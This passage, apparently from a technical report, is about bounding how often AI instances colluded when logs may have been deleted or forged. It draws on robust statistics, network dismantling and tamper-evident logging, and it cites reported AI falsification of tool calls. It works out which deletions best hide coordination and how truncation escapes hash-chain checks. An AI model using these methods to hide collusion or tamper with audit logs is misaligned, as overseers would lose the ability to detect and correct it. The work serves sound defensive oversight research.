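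*Node-Differentially Private Estimation of the Number of Connected Components* (2023) bounds how many pieces a group can break into when one node is removed. The removed node must have had a partner in each piece, and partners in different pieces cannot be linked to each other. The number of pieces therefore cannot exceed the size of the largest set of mutually unlinked partners that any node has. If a hub links 99 instances that have no other links, deleting its log can make all 99 seem unconnected. Deletion can shrink a fully linked group but cannot split it.

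*NetBreaker* (2026), a benchmark for network dismantling methods, defines network dismantling as finding the smallest set of nodes whose removal shrinks the largest connected group to a chosen fraction of the original network. Braunstein, Dall'Asta and Semerjian (2016), in *Network dismantling*, conclude that ranking nodes one at a time cannot find the best set. Suppose two groups of 50 instances are connected only through two go-betweens, each with a partner in both groups. Deleting either go-between's log leaves the groups connected, but deleting both logs separates them. Each go-between may have only two partners, so a search for the best-connected instances would miss both.

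Dismantling is also NP-hard, and Ren and Antulov-Fantulin (2019) explain in *Ensemble approach for generalized network dismantling* that no efficient method can be guaranteed to come arbitrarily close to the smallest dismantling set. But an adversary needs only a small enough set, and Braunstein and colleagues offer an efficient algorithm for finding good ones.

The largest true group is at least as large as the largest visible group, which here has 30 instances. If detecting a link requires both instances' logs, the upper limit is all 1,000 instances. That limit falls if no instance had more than five partners, because the 100 deleted instances then had at most 500 links in total. Call each visible group, and each surviving instance outside those groups, a piece. Connecting the deleted instances and the pieces takes at least one link fewer than their combined number, so 500 links can join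 the 100 deleted instances to at most 401 pieces. Those could be the three groups of 30 and 398 innocent-looking instances, which together with the 100 deleted ones make a group of 588.

Logs that list partners support stronger conclusions:

- If all three groups list the same deleted partner, they were one group of at least 91.
- If each group lists a different deleted partner and no others, the largest group had between 31 and 190 members, because the deleted instances may have worked with one another.
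- If no surviving log lists a deleted partner, the three groups really were separate, but the deleted instances could have formed another group of up to 100.

The number of groups is hard to estimate even when nodes go missing at random. *Estimating the Number of Connected Components in a Graph via Subgraph Sampling* (2018) describes early estimators by the statistician Ove Frank whose performance guarantees cover only two kinds of network: those in which every member of a group is linked to every other, and those with no closed loops of links.

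### Network statistics with missing links

Economists face similar gaps when some people do not answer a survey about their friends. Thirkettle (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Network Statistics with Missing Link Data*, obtains worst-case bounds by calculating a statistic twice, first with every missing link absent and then with every missing link present. The two results are exact limits for any monotone statistic, meaning one that an extra link can move in only one direction. For other statistics, an investigator might have to check every combination of absent and present links, and 94,950 unseen pairs have 2<sup>94,950</sup> combinations.

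The number of linked pairs, the number of instances with at least one partner and the size of the largest group are all monotone. A common measure of clustering, the share of an instance's partners that also worked with each other, is not monotone because a new link can raise or lower it.

Extra restrictions on the missing links can make the range harder to calculate even as they narrow it. In an example from *Partial Identification under Imperfect Measurement* (2026), researchers see only network links above a known strength, and people's hidden roles determine which weaker links exist. Every assignment of roles produces the same reported network, so finding the assignment with the most total influence among treated people can require a difficult search over all possible assignments.

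Thirkettle narrows the worst-case bounds with a model of how people choose their friends. His main test uses Katz–Bonacich centrality, a measure of influence that counts every chain of links leading to a person and gives longer chains less weight. In one simulation, the true value was 4.020 and the worst-case bounds were 2.850 to 5.532. The model narrowed the bounds to 4.016 to 4.239. The paper's headline result, also from simulation, is that worst-case bounds are 44 times wider than the model's.

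The narrower bounds require that links be missing at random and that the researcher know who everyone is and have data on the characteristics that influence friendships. They also require that nobody in the network wants to drop a link, that no two people both want to add one, and that having more friends makes a person more attractive as a friend. A researcher might defend these assumptions for pupils in a school, but an adversary who chooses which logs to delete violates the first one.

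Chandrasekhar and Lewis also fill in missing links with a model fitted to the observed part of each network. In numerical experiments with only a third of people sampled, treating the incomplete networks as complete put estimates of economic effects off by 90% on average when the analysis compared whole networks. After reconstruction, the median bias was 5.7%. But the unsampled people were missing at random. If an adversary deleted the logs of all the hubs, a model fitted to the remaining logs would underestimate how common hubs are, and the reconstruction would leave them out.

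*Non-Randomly Sampled Networks* finds that when people are not missing at random, the bias depends on which groups are missing most often. The weighting it proposes as a remedy cannot correct for deletions that depend on the links themselves. Estimates of how something spread through a network may be unreliable even when the share of wrongly recorded links shrinks towards zero as the network grows, according to a literature review in *Team Networks with Partially Observed Links* (2025).

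### Random graphs with corrupted nodes

Statisticians have also studied adversaries in a much simpler model, the Erdős–Rényi random graph, in which each pair of nodes is linked independently with the same probability p. In *Robust Estimation for Random Graphs*, Acharya, Jain and colleagues (2021) try to estimate p after an adversary has corrupted a share γ of the nodes. The adversary can add or remove any link that involves a corrupted node, and the analyst does not know which nodes are corrupted.

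The obvious estimate, the share of pairs with a link, performs poorly. An adversary who can corrupt a fraction γ of the nodes can pick them at random and either give them every possible link or remove all their links. With probability at least one half, the error is then at least γ/2. If 1% of nodes are corrupt, that is half a percentage point, however large the network. Using the median number of links per node is no better. Discarding the nodes with the most and fewest links before averaging reduces the error to the order of γ², but a more careful adversary can prevent any further improvement.

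Acharya and colleagues do better by looking for patterns that chance would not produce. Their algorithm takes a table with a row and a column for each node, containing a 1 for each link and a 0 otherwise, and subtracts the average from every entry. In an uncorrupted random graph, this leaves noise with no strong pattern. If corrupted nodes have substantially distorted the average, they also create a strong pattern, and the table's leading eigenvector, a set of weights that captures its strongest pattern, gives those nodes substantial weight. The algorithm removes a node at random, favouring those with large weights, and repeats the process. It then keeps the version of the network with the weakest pattern, discards the nodes with the most unusual numbers of links, and calculates the share of the remaining pairs that are linked.

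When γ is below 1/60, the error of this estimate is at most a constant times

√(p(1−p) log n) / n + γ√(p(1−p) log(1/γ)) / √n + γ log n / n

where n is the number of nodes. The first term would remain without an adversary, and the other two are the cost of corruption. The second term shrinks as the network grows. With 100 times as many nodes it is a tenth as large, while the simple average can still be wrong by γ/2. Acharya and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors, even if the adversary has to choose its nodes without seeing the network.

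They also give a much slower method that works for any γ below one half. In *Improved Robust Estimation for Erdős-Rényi Graphs*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2025) later found an efficient algorithm that works up to the same limit and is more accurate when nodes have few partners. Some sparse networks still can't be estimated reliably, because if the average number of partners falls towards zero as the network grows, most nodes have no links, and an adversary who controls a fixed share of the nodes can erase every link.

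No method can work once γ reaches one half. In a network with no links, an adversary that controls half the nodes can link them all to one another. The result looks identical to a fully linked network in which the adversary controls the other half and has removed all of that half's links, so the true p could be 0 or 1. The first attack requires forging links, which a deletion-only adversary cannot do. An investigator with a register also knows which instances are missing and does not have to work out which remaining links are genuine.

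In a random graph, an adversary who can only delete records has little effect on estimates of p, the probability that two nodes are linked. Acharya and colleagues prove that the share of linked pairs stays close to p in any subset containing most of the uncorrupted nodes, even if an adversary chose the subset. Suppose 1,000 instances formed links at random with a probability of 0.8%, so that each had about eight partners. If the adversary deleted the logs of the 100 best-connected instances, the share of linked pairs among the survivors would fall only to about 0.7%. Without the random-graph assumption, the same surviving logs would be consistent with a share anywhere from 0.6% to 19.6% among all 1,000 instances. The assumption narrows the range because it rules out hubs and tightly linked groups, which an adversary would most want to hide.

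The surviving logs can show that the assumption is wrong. In the original running example, 0.99% of visible pairs have a link. If those links were random, each of the 900 surviving instances would have about nine visible partners on average, and the chance that a given instance had none would be less than one in 7,000. In fact, 810 of them have none.

Even when the model fits, a robust estimate of p can miss collusion entirely. Ten instances that all work with one another account for only 45 pairs, or 0.009% of all pairs. An estimator designed to withstand corrupted nodes would give little weight to these ten instances, although they may be what the investigator is looking for.

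Finding such a group among ordinary, permitted links is closer to the planted clique problem in computer science. In its standard form, half of all pairs are already linked, and the task is to tell whether somebody has added a fully linked group. Acharya and colleagues note that this is possible in principle once the group has more than about 2 log₂ n members out of n, or roughly 20 out of 1,000. The known efficient algorithms need more than about √n members, or 32 out of 1,000.

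## Contamination models: deleting, adding and replacing records

The range of 9% to 19% in the running example holds only if every surviving log is genuine. An adversary who can write to the logs may have planted false ones or overwritten real ones. This risk is real, since METR has found falsified tool calls. Statisticians describe such an adversary with a contamination model, a statement of how much of the data the adversary may change and how.

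### Three kinds of tampering

The Swiss statistician Peter Huber introduced the best-known contamination model in 1964. In his model, a share 1−ε of the observed records comes from the population of interest and the remaining ε can come from anywhere, so the adversary adds records but deletes none. Under subtractive contamination, the adversary deletes up to a share δ of the genuine records and adds none. Under total-variation contamination, it can replace up to a share ε of the records with any others it chooses.

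A budget of 5% refers to a different total in each model. For deletion, it is 5% of the records that once existed. For addition, *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) sets the budget so that false records make up the stated share of the final dataset, which means 50 false logs among 1,000 in hand. Replacement leaves the number of records unchanged. With an observed rate q of 10%, the three models give these ranges:

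| What the adversary can do | Range for the true rate | With q = 10% and a 5% budget |
|---|---|---|
| Delete records | (1−δ)q to (1−δ)q + δ | 9.5% to 14.5% |
| Add records | (q−ε)/(1−ε) to q/(1−ε) | 5.3% to 10.5% |
| Replace records | q−ε to q+ε | 5% to 15% |

For the middle row, suppose an investigator holds 1,000 logs, of which 100 show coordination and 50 are forged. If all 50 forged logs show coordination, only 50 of the 950 genuine logs do, or 5.3%. If none of the forged logs do, 100 of the 950 genuine logs do, or 10.5%. Adding forged logs can greatly exaggerate a low rate of coordination but can hardly conceal a higher one, while deleting logs has the reverse effect.

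Replacing a record amounts to deleting one and adding another. An adversary who deletes 5% of the original logs and then adds forgeries until they make up 5% of the final set can produce the same errors as one who replaces 5%. The range is again 5% to 15%.

The choice of model matters most for the claim that some coordination occurred. That claim has a breakdown share of 100% against deletion but only 10% against addition or replacement, because under those two models all 100 incriminating logs could be false. The claim that fewer than half of the instances coordinated has a breakdown share of 44.4% against deletion, 40% against replacement and 80% against addition. An investigator who cannot rule out forgery should therefore worry more about the lower limit than the upper one.

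Horowitz and Manski derived the formulas for adding and replacing in 1995, in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*, but they classified errors differently. They call data contaminated if the errors are independent of the records' true contents, and corrupted if the errors may depend on them. Suppose an adversary overwrote 50 of 1,000 logs. If it picked them without regard to their contents, the other 950 are a fair sample, and the true rate lies between 5.3% and 10.5%, apart from sampling error. If it may have picked them because of their contents, the range is 5% to 15%. An investigator who suspects a cover-up should use the wider range.

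### What the adversary sees before it acts

An adaptive adversary sees the whole dataset before deciding what to change, while an oblivious adversary must choose its changes before the data exist. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) explains that Huber's adversary is weaker still, because it must also draw its false records independently of one another.

An oblivious adversary can still be selective. It could decide in advance to delete every log that mentions a certain shared folder, which would badly bias the surviving logs. But it could not react to chance features of the dataset, such as which two logs happen to match.

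Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, describe a task where it matters whether the adversary is adaptive or oblivious. An analyst has to estimate how many different values a source produces when all are equally common. Suppose the instances used 10,000 message channels equally often and an investigator samples 400 messages. About eight pairs of messages will share a channel, and the investigator can estimate the number of channels from the number of such pairs. An adaptive adversary can find these pairs and delete one message from each, or about 2% of the sample. The remaining messages then look as if they came from an unlimited supply of channels. An oblivious adversary does not know which messages will share a channel. In general, if there could be up to m values, the analyst needs roughly √m records against oblivious deletion and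 roughly m against adaptive deletion.

Blanc and Valiant also prove that an adaptive adversary's advantage is limited. If an analysis of n records works against an oblivious adversary, an analyst can make it work against an adaptive one by collecting a much larger dataset and analysing only n records picked from it at random. The adversary does not know which records the analyst will pick, so it cannot tailor its changes to them. They conclude that keeping data hidden from an adversary adds little protection.

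However, the guarantee requires a dataset on the order of n⁴ records. For an analysis of 100 logs, that is 100 million records, ignoring constants, and an investigator with 900 surviving logs cannot collect more. The ranges in the table above do not depend on this result. They cover every possible choice of records, including one made by an adversary who has read them all.

### When deletion makes coordinating and innocent logs look alike

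Investigators also need to tell from a log whether the AI instance that produced it coordinated with others. Suppose coordinating and innocent instances produce the same types of log entry in different proportions. Let C(x) be the share of entries of type x in coordinating logs, and I(x) the share in innocent ones. The conditions below follow from arithmetic on these shares.

If the adversary deletes a share δ of the entries, the rest make up a larger part of what remains. The share of any one type can grow by a factor of at most 1/(1−δ), which happens if all its entries survive, but it can shrink to zero. If innocent logs are intact, the adversary can therefore make coordinating logs look innocent only if, for every type of entry,

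I(x) / C(x) ≤ 1/(1−δ)

When this condition holds, the adversary can succeed by keeping each entry of type x with probability (1−δ)I(x)/C(x). This is the rejection sampling that Koyuncu and colleagues describe.

If the adversary can also delete entries from innocent logs, it can trim both kinds of log to a common distribution. For each entry type x, the share kept in both is at most the smaller of C(x) and I(x). These smaller shares sum to 1 minus the total-variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that C and I assign to any event. At least 1−δ of the entries must survive, so the adversary can make the two kinds of log match if and only if the total-variation distance is at most δ.

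Suppose a telltale event, such as opening a particular shared file, accounts for 10% of entries in innocent logs and 30% in coordinating ones. An adversary can hide the difference by deleting 22.2% of the entries in coordinating logs, all of them telltale. In a log of 100 entries, that leaves about 8 telltale entries out of 78, or 10%. If the adversary can also delete entries from innocent logs, removing 20% from each kind is enough. Deleting 20 telltale entries from every 100 in coordinating logs and 20 ordinary entries from every 100 in innocent logs leaves 10 telltale entries out of 80, or 12.5%, in both. Both kinds of log have then lost the same share of entries, so the amount missing doesn't distinguish them either.

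Hiding the difference is much harder for an adversary who can only delete whole logs. Suppose each log has ten entries, and whether one entry is telltale is independent of the others. Then 34.9% of innocent logs contain no telltale entry, compared with 2.8% of coordinating logs. To make the coordinating logs look like a fair sample of innocent ones, the adversary has to delete logs with telltale entries until those without any make up 34.9% of the remainder. This requires deleting at least 91.9% of the coordinating logs.

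| What the adversary can delete | Share it must delete if innocent logs are intact | Share it must delete if it prunes both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Single entries | 22.2% | 20% |
| Whole logs of ten entries | 91.9% | 58.7% |

With twenty entries per log and innocent logs intact, the share rises to 99.3%. Safeguards that stop an adversary from editing inside a log are therefore worth having even if the adversary can still delete the whole log. But these are shares of the coordinating instances' logs, which may be a small part of the total. If 100 of 1,000 instances coordinated, deleting 92 of their logs removes only 9.2% of all logs.

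A similar threshold appears when an analyst tries to match records of the same people across two databases. *Database Matching Under Adversarial Column Deletions* (Bakirtas and Erkip, 2022) considers an adversary who examines one database and then deletes some of its columns to protect privacy. If each entry takes one of five equally likely values, two unrelated people differ in about 80% of columns. An adversary who can delete more than 80% can remove every column in which they differ, leaving two identical rows. The number of people an analyst can tell apart then no longer grows exponentially with the number of columns, although it still does if the same share is deleted at random. Below the threshold, adversarial deletion is still much more damaging than random deletion. When half the columns are deleted, each original column contributes about 0.32 bits towards telling people apart if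 an adversary chose the deletions, compared with 1.16 bits if they were random.

### Tests that allow for tampering

Even if deletion cannot make the two kinds of log identical, it can make the usual statistical test give the wrong answer. A likelihood-ratio test weights each entry by its probability in a coordinating log divided by its probability in an innocent one. In the example above, a telltale entry has a weight of 3 and an ordinary entry a weight of 7/9, or about 0.78. The investigator multiplies the weights of all entries and concludes that the instance coordinated if the product is large enough. This is the best possible test for untouched data. But if some very rare type of entry has a weight of 1,000, a single forged entry of that type could outweigh dozens of genuine entries.

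In Huber's remedy, published in 1965, the investigator clips the weights by setting an upper and a lower threshold and moving any weight outside them to the nearer one. As Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) explain in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, Huber proved that with the right thresholds this is the best test against an adversary who adds or replaces records. The clipped test is also the ordinary test for the least favourable pair of distributions, meaning the pair that is hardest to tell apart among those the adversary can produce.

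Vallinayagam and colleagues extend Huber's theory to deletion. In the telltale example with a 5% cap on deletion, the adversary does best by deleting telltale entries from coordinating logs and ordinary entries from innocent ones. Telltale entries then make up 25 of 95 entries (26.3%) in coordinating logs and 10 of 95 (10.5%) in innocent ones. The weight of a telltale entry falls from 3 to 2.5, and the weight of an ordinary entry rises from 0.78 to 0.82.

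The number of log entries an investigator needs depends on the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how different two distributions are. Halving the squared distance roughly doubles the number of entries needed. The table gives the worst case for each cap in the telltale example.

| Cap on the deleted share | Telltale entries in coordinating logs | Telltale entries in innocent logs | Entries needed, compared with no deletion |
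|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 10% | 1 |
| 5% | 26.3% | 10.5% | 1.5 times |
| 10% | 22.2% | 11.1% | 2.9 times |
| 15% | 17.6% | 11.8% | 9.5 times |
| 19% | 13.6% | 12.3% | about 200 times |
| 20% | 12.5% | 12.5% | no number is enough |

Raising the cap from 15% to 19% makes the task about twenty times harder. Vallinayagam and colleagues show that the jumps can be even more abrupt. For some pairs of distributions, a change in the cap that is tiny relative to the cap multiplies the required amount of data by a power of its original size. Setting the cap slightly too high can therefore greatly increase the amount of data a test needs.

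Setting the deletion budget too low is worse. A test designed for a 15% budget would treat a long log as evidence of coordination if more than about 14.5% of its entries were telltale. If the adversary deleted 19%, a log of coordinating AIs would have only 13.6%, and the test would miss the coordination. A longer log would make this error more likely. Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the investigator underestimates the budget very slightly. The rates of false accusation and missed coordination can then add up to nearly 100%, which is about as bad as guessing.

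Allowing for forgery as well as deletion has a more predictable effect. In the telltale example, an adversary who prunes both kinds of log has to delete 20% of entries to make them match. One who can replace entries needs to change only 10%, since turning 10 telltale entries out of 100 into ordinary ones, and doing the reverse in innocent logs, gives a telltale share of 20% in both. One who can only add entries has to fabricate 16.7% of the final log. Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that the factor of two between deletion and replacement is general. Up to a constant factor, a test against replacement needs no more data than a test against slightly more than twice as much deletion. They also find that, for such tests, letting the adversary see the data first is equivalent to an arbitrarily small percentage change in its budget.

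### How far deletion can move an average

When an adversary deletes records, an investigator cannot put an upper limit on an average, such as the number of messages per instance, without knowing something about the full set of records. Knowing a limit on how widely the values in that set were spread is enough.

Suppose the full set has standard deviation σ, and an adversary deletes a share δ of it. If the average of the survivors lies a distance a from the original average, the deleted records must lie on the other side, at an average distance of a(1−δ)/δ, for the two groups to balance. Those distances alone contribute a²(1−δ)/δ to the variance of the full set, which cannot exceed σ². The average can therefore move by at most

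σ√(δ / (1−δ))

An adversary who deletes 10% of the records can move the average by at most 0.33 standard deviations. If the number of messages per instance had a standard deviation of 30, the average could move by at most 10 messages. An adversary can reach the limit exactly. For a yes-or-no trait with a rate of 10%, the standard deviation is 0.3, so the limit is 10 percentage points. If 10% of instances coordinated and the adversary deleted all their logs, the observed rate would fall by that amount, from 10% to zero.

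The formula requires the standard deviation of all the records, including the deleted ones. An investigator who calculates it from the surviving records may get a figure that is far too small, because deleting the instances that sent the most messages reduces the spread as well as the average. It is safer to bound the standard deviation using a limit that the operator enforced, such as a maximum number of messages per instance. If every count lies between 0 and 100, the standard deviation cannot exceed 50.

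Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017), in *Resilience*, use this property to defend against forged records. They call a dataset resilient if the average of every large part of it is close to the average of the whole. If a set of genuine records is resilient and an adversary adds false ones, the analyst can look for any large resilient subset of the combined data and use its average. This subset and the genuine set are both large, so they must share many records. Because both are resilient, their averages must be close to the average of the shared records, and so to each other.

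If false records make up a share ε of the data, the error is at most twice the shift that an adversary could cause by deleting a share ε/(1−ε) of the genuine records. With 10% false records, that share is 11.1%, and the formula above gives a maximum error of about 0.71 standard deviations, roughly twice the maximum error from deleting 10% of the records. The method checks every subset, which takes exponential time, but Steinhardt and colleagues also give faster algorithms for some cases.

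An adversary who can add records, unlike one who can only delete them, can make half the dataset a copy of the genuine data with every value shifted by the same amount. The analyst can then only guess which half is genuine.

### Hiding values without inventing them

In *Estimation beyond Missing (Completely) at Random*, Ma, Verchand and colleagues (2024) examine how much an analyst gains from knowing that an adversary can hide values but not invent them. They compare two models. Under arbitrary contamination, some records go missing at random and others can come from any source, as in Huber's model. Under realisable contamination, every record is genuine, but the adversary influences which ones the analyst sees.

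Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas (2026) define the second model in *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination*. For each possible value, the adversary chooses the probability that a record with that value goes missing, up to a maximum of ε. If ε is 40%, records with high values might go missing 40% of the time and others never, but every record has at least a 60% chance of surviving.

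Ma and colleagues find something similar in an income survey for which official records gave the earnings even of people who did not answer. People with low or high incomes answered less often, so the missing answers were not random, but the chance of answering stayed between 60% and 85% across the whole income range.

The advantage over Huber's model can be large. Suppose each log has a suspicion score, the scores follow a normal distribution with a known spread, and the investigator wants the average. Under arbitrary contamination with no random loss, the error never falls below a certain size, however many logs there are, and it has no limit once half of them are contaminated. Under realisable contamination, the error shrinks towards zero as the number of logs n grows, even if ε is well above one half. It is roughly proportional to

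σ log(1/(1−ε)) / √(log n)

The simplest estimator that achieves this is the midpoint between the highest and lowest surviving scores, which uses almost none of the data. It works because the tails of a normal distribution thin out so quickly. If an adversary hides a random half of the above-average scores, the average of the survivors is too low by 0.27 standard deviations, however many logs there are. But with 1,000 logs, the highest surviving score falls by only about 0.2, so the midpoint is too low by about 0.1 on average. With a million logs, the bias is about 0.07. The midpoint also varies a good deal by chance, so Ma and colleagues offer a steadier estimator, which is the average that best fits all the observed scores under some permitted pattern of survival.

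The error shrinks extremely slowly as logs are added, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the logarithm of their number. To halve it, an investigator would have to raise the number of logs to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion. Ma and colleagues prove that no estimator can do fundamentally better when ε is fixed.

The result also depends on the exact shape of the distribution. If the investigator knows only that the tails are at least as thin as those of a normal distribution, some error remains no matter how many logs there are. This remaining error is still smaller than under arbitrary contamination, and it stays finite even when most of the data are contaminated.

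The gain requires both that the adversary cannot invent records and that every kind of record has some minimum chance of surviving. Without the second condition, an adversary who can only delete records, up to 5% of the total, can delete the highest 5% of scores. In a sample of 1,000, the top of the surviving range then falls from about 3.2 standard deviations above average to about 1.6, and the midpoint is off by 0.8. No other estimator can remove the error completely. Two normal populations whose averages differ by 0.125 standard deviations have a total-variation distance of 5%, so an adversary can make them look identical by deleting 5% of each.

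*High-dimensional estimation with missing data* (Verchand, Pensia and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast between realisable contamination and truncation, which can remove whole tails of the distribution. An investigator of AI collusion would need a reason to believe that every record had the minimum chance of surviving, and there is strong reason to doubt this if an adversary reads the logs and deletes the worst of them.

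*Adaptive confidence intervals with missing data* (Ma, Verchand and colleagues, 2026) examines how short a confidence interval can be when the analyst does not know how much of the data was lost at random. Even if all the loss was random, the interval shrinks only as 1/√(log n), instead of 1/√n, unless the analyst knows this. If the spread of the scores is also unknown, the interval does not shrink to zero. Its length then depends on the sum of the share lost at random and the share under the adversary's influence. An investigator who cannot tell random loss from deliberate deletion therefore has to treat every missing record as possibly deleted by the adversary.

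Logs with many measurements also create a computing problem. Let d be the number of measurements per log and ρ the acceptable error. Verchand and colleagues show that about d·e^(1/ρ²) logs contain enough information when ε is fixed, but that several broad families of fast algorithms need about d^(1/ρ²). Ignoring constants, with 100 measurements and an error of half a standard deviation, about 5,500 logs would contain enough information, but these algorithms would need about 100 million. Diakonikolas and colleagues find much the same gap. The gap largely disappears for linear regression, where Verchand and colleagues have a fast method that comes close to the theoretical limit.

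The slow improvement with more data does not apply to the rate of coordination itself, because a yes-or-no classification has no tails to examine. Assuming a minimum chance of survival can still narrow the range. In the running example, suppose every log had at least an 80% chance of surviving, whatever it contained. Ignoring chance variation, the 90 surviving incriminating logs would then have come from at most about 112, and the upper limit would fall from 19% to about 11.3%. A minimum of 50% would give a limit of 18%, and one below about 47% would make no difference. A larger run with the same proportions would reduce chance variation but not change these limits.

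## How the deleted share can be measured or capped

An investigator can measure or cap the deleted share with a count fixed before the deletions, such as the launch register in the running example. The investigator can also use a log designed to reveal tampering or compare two incomplete copies of the same records.

### Counts fixed in advance

A launch register is a list of instances that the scheduling software updates as it starts each one. An investigator can compare it with the surviving logs to find the share of logs missing, provided the instances cannot edit the list. Some of the missing logs may never have existed, because an instance can crash before it writes anything. If 40 of the 100 missing instances crashed at launch, only 960 logs ever existed, and the range for the true rate narrows from 9%–19% to 9.4%–15.6%. An investigator who cannot identify the crashes should count them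 as deletions, which makes the range wider but keeps it valid.

A register can also omit copies of the model that instances start without going through the scheduler. Those copies are missing from the logs too, so the investigator underestimates the deleted share. A register also doesn't show whether entries are missing from within a log.

Sequence numbers can reveal some deleted records. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises AI agents' actions from a separate machine, numbers every row of its audit log in order and reports the first gap. If an instance's log has 4,500 entries and the last is number 5,000, then 500 entries, or 10%, are missing. But an adversary who deleted the final 500 entries would leave a log numbered from 1 to 4,500 with no gaps, and one who can edit the file could hide any deletion by renumbering the remaining entries.

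Billing totals measure activity, which can be used to bound the number of missing logs. Suppose a cloud provider billed the operator for 50 million tokens (the pieces of text that language models read and write), and the 900 surviving logs account for 45 million. The missing logs then account for the other 5 million. If no instance could use more than 100,000 tokens, at least 50 logs are missing. An upper limit requires a known minimum use per instance. If every instance had to read 5,000 tokens of instructions before it started, at most 1,000 logs are missing, so the deleted share is at most 53%. This cap is weak because the same number of tokens could come from a few busy instances or many nearly idle ones. The bill also leaves out anything the instances did through other people's accounts.

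### Logs designed to reveal tampering

In a tamper-evident log, deleting or changing an entry leaves an inconsistency that a later check can find. The basic tool is a hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of data. Anybody can compute one, but nobody can feasibly find different data with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, each entry carries a hash of its own contents combined with the previous entry's hash:

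Y<sub>j</sub> = H(D<sub>j</sub>, Y<sub>j−1</sub>)

Here D<sub>j</sub> is the content of entry j and H is the hash function. If an adversary deletes entry 41 from a log of 60, the hash in entry 42 no longer matches what comes before it. But an adversary who can rewrite the whole file can recompute every later hash.

To prevent this, the logging machine adds a message authentication code to each entry, a tag that nobody can compute without a secret key. An adversary who takes over the machine can steal its current key, so the machine must constantly change keys and destroy the old ones. The adversary then can't forge tags for earlier entries, a property called forward security. Bellare and Yee (2001, first version 1998) applied it to logs that have to survive a break-in.

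Many later systems build on a scheme that Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, described and then published in a journal as *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). It works as follows:

1. The logging machine shares a secret starting key with a trusted machine elsewhere.
2. For each new entry, it computes the next hash in the chain and tags it with the current key.
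3. It hashes the key to produce the next one and erases the old key.
4. The trusted machine, which knows the starting key, later recomputes all the keys and checks the log.

A hash cannot be reversed, so an adversary that takes over after entry 60 gets the key for entry 61 but none of the earlier keys. It can delete old entries but cannot forge replacements. If it deletes entries 31 to 40, the chain breaks at entry 41, and the adversary lacks the keys to repair it.

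### Why a removed tail can pass unnoticed

Suppose the adversary instead deletes entries 41 to 60 and writes nothing more. The first 40 entries still have correct hashes and tags, because none of them depends on later entries. The file looks exactly like an honest log that stopped at entry 40. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, call this a truncation attack and consider it realistic because an intruder wants to remove the entries written just before the break-in. The trusted machine can detect the attack only if it knows how many entries to expect. To know that, it would need either constant contact with the logging machine or entries written at a fixed rate, but most systems write an entry only when something happens.

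Schneier and Kelsey's scheme gives partial protection. When the machine closes a log properly, it writes a final entry and erases the key, so an adversary who arrives later cannot shorten the log and forge an earlier ending. A log still open when the adversary arrives has no final entry to protect it.

Ma and Tsudik propose merging the tags of all entries into one running tag and erasing the individual ones. An adversary who deletes entries cannot remove their tags from the running tag, so the shortened log fails the check. The failure shows that the log has changed but not how many entries are missing, so the investigator still cannot cap the deleted share.

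A commitment published outside the log can show how many records the log should contain. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume that the logging machine may be dishonest. Each time it adds an event, it must sign and publish a commitment, which contains the event's position in the log and a single hash that depends on every event so far. An auditor who holds the commitment for event 60 can demand proof that all 60 events are still there, which a machine that has kept only 40 cannot supply.

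Crosby and Wallach keep the proofs short by arranging the events as the leaves of a tree. Each node above the leaves holds a hash of the two nodes below it, and the hash at the top is the commitment. To prove that an event is still present, the machine supplies only the hashes needed to recompute the path from that event to the top. In a log of 80 million events, such a proof takes 3 kilobytes, compared with about 800 megabytes for a classic hash chain. A second kind of proof shows that an old commitment and a new one are consistent on the events they share, which makes it possible to detect a machine that rolls back its history and writes a different one.

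Suppose a machine deposits a commitment with an outside party after every 100 entries. If the last deposit covers entry 4,500 and the surviving log ends there, the adversary can have deleted at most 99 later entries, so the deleted share is at most 2.2%. This cap holds only while the machine keeps to its schedule. An adversary who controls the machine could stop the deposits, but the outside party would know roughly when they stopped.

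Commitments are useful only if somebody checks them. As Crosby and Wallach point out, if a commitment will predictably go unaudited, the machine that issued it can tamper with the events it covers. The machine could also show different histories to different auditors, so the auditors need to compare the commitments they receive.

The commitments also have to be out of the adversary's reach. In *aiAuthZ*, someone with enough access can rewrite the entire audit table, and only a copy of the latest hash held elsewhere would reveal the change. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly notes that outsiders still have to trust operators who run the log within their own systems.

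Schneier and Kelsey also suggest that logging machines record one another's latest hashes, so that shortening one log would contradict the others. This fails if the adversary controls every machine holding the relevant hashes, so the operator should assign partners at random. If the adversary controlled 100 of 1,000 machines and each machine had three random partners, there would be about a one in 1,000 chance that the adversary also controlled all three partners of a given machine under its control.

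### Events that nobody recorded

Even a perfect tamper-evident log covers only the events that entered it. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that once an adversary controls the logging machine, the adversary can make it write anything. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), an audit system for AI agents, protects recorded events but explicitly does not aim to guarantee that every event reaches the recorder.

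*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that cryptography cannot reveal actions left out of a log. The proof compares two possible histories. In the first, an agent sends two emails, both with approval. In the second, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of the log. The two logs are identical, and so are their signatures, hash chains and outside commitments. So no check based only on the log can reliably confirm that every email had approval.

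Confirming that claim requires a record the agent does not write, such as the log of a mail gateway that every external email must pass through. In one of Zhao's hypothetical cases, the agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its normal path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao also cites an experiment that injected 28 omissions and fabrications into a log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over that log flagged none, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

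An event that was never recorded can mislead an investigator as much as one whose record was deleted. If the cap allows only for deletions, the resulting range covers only coordination that was recorded in the first place.

### Two overlapping sources

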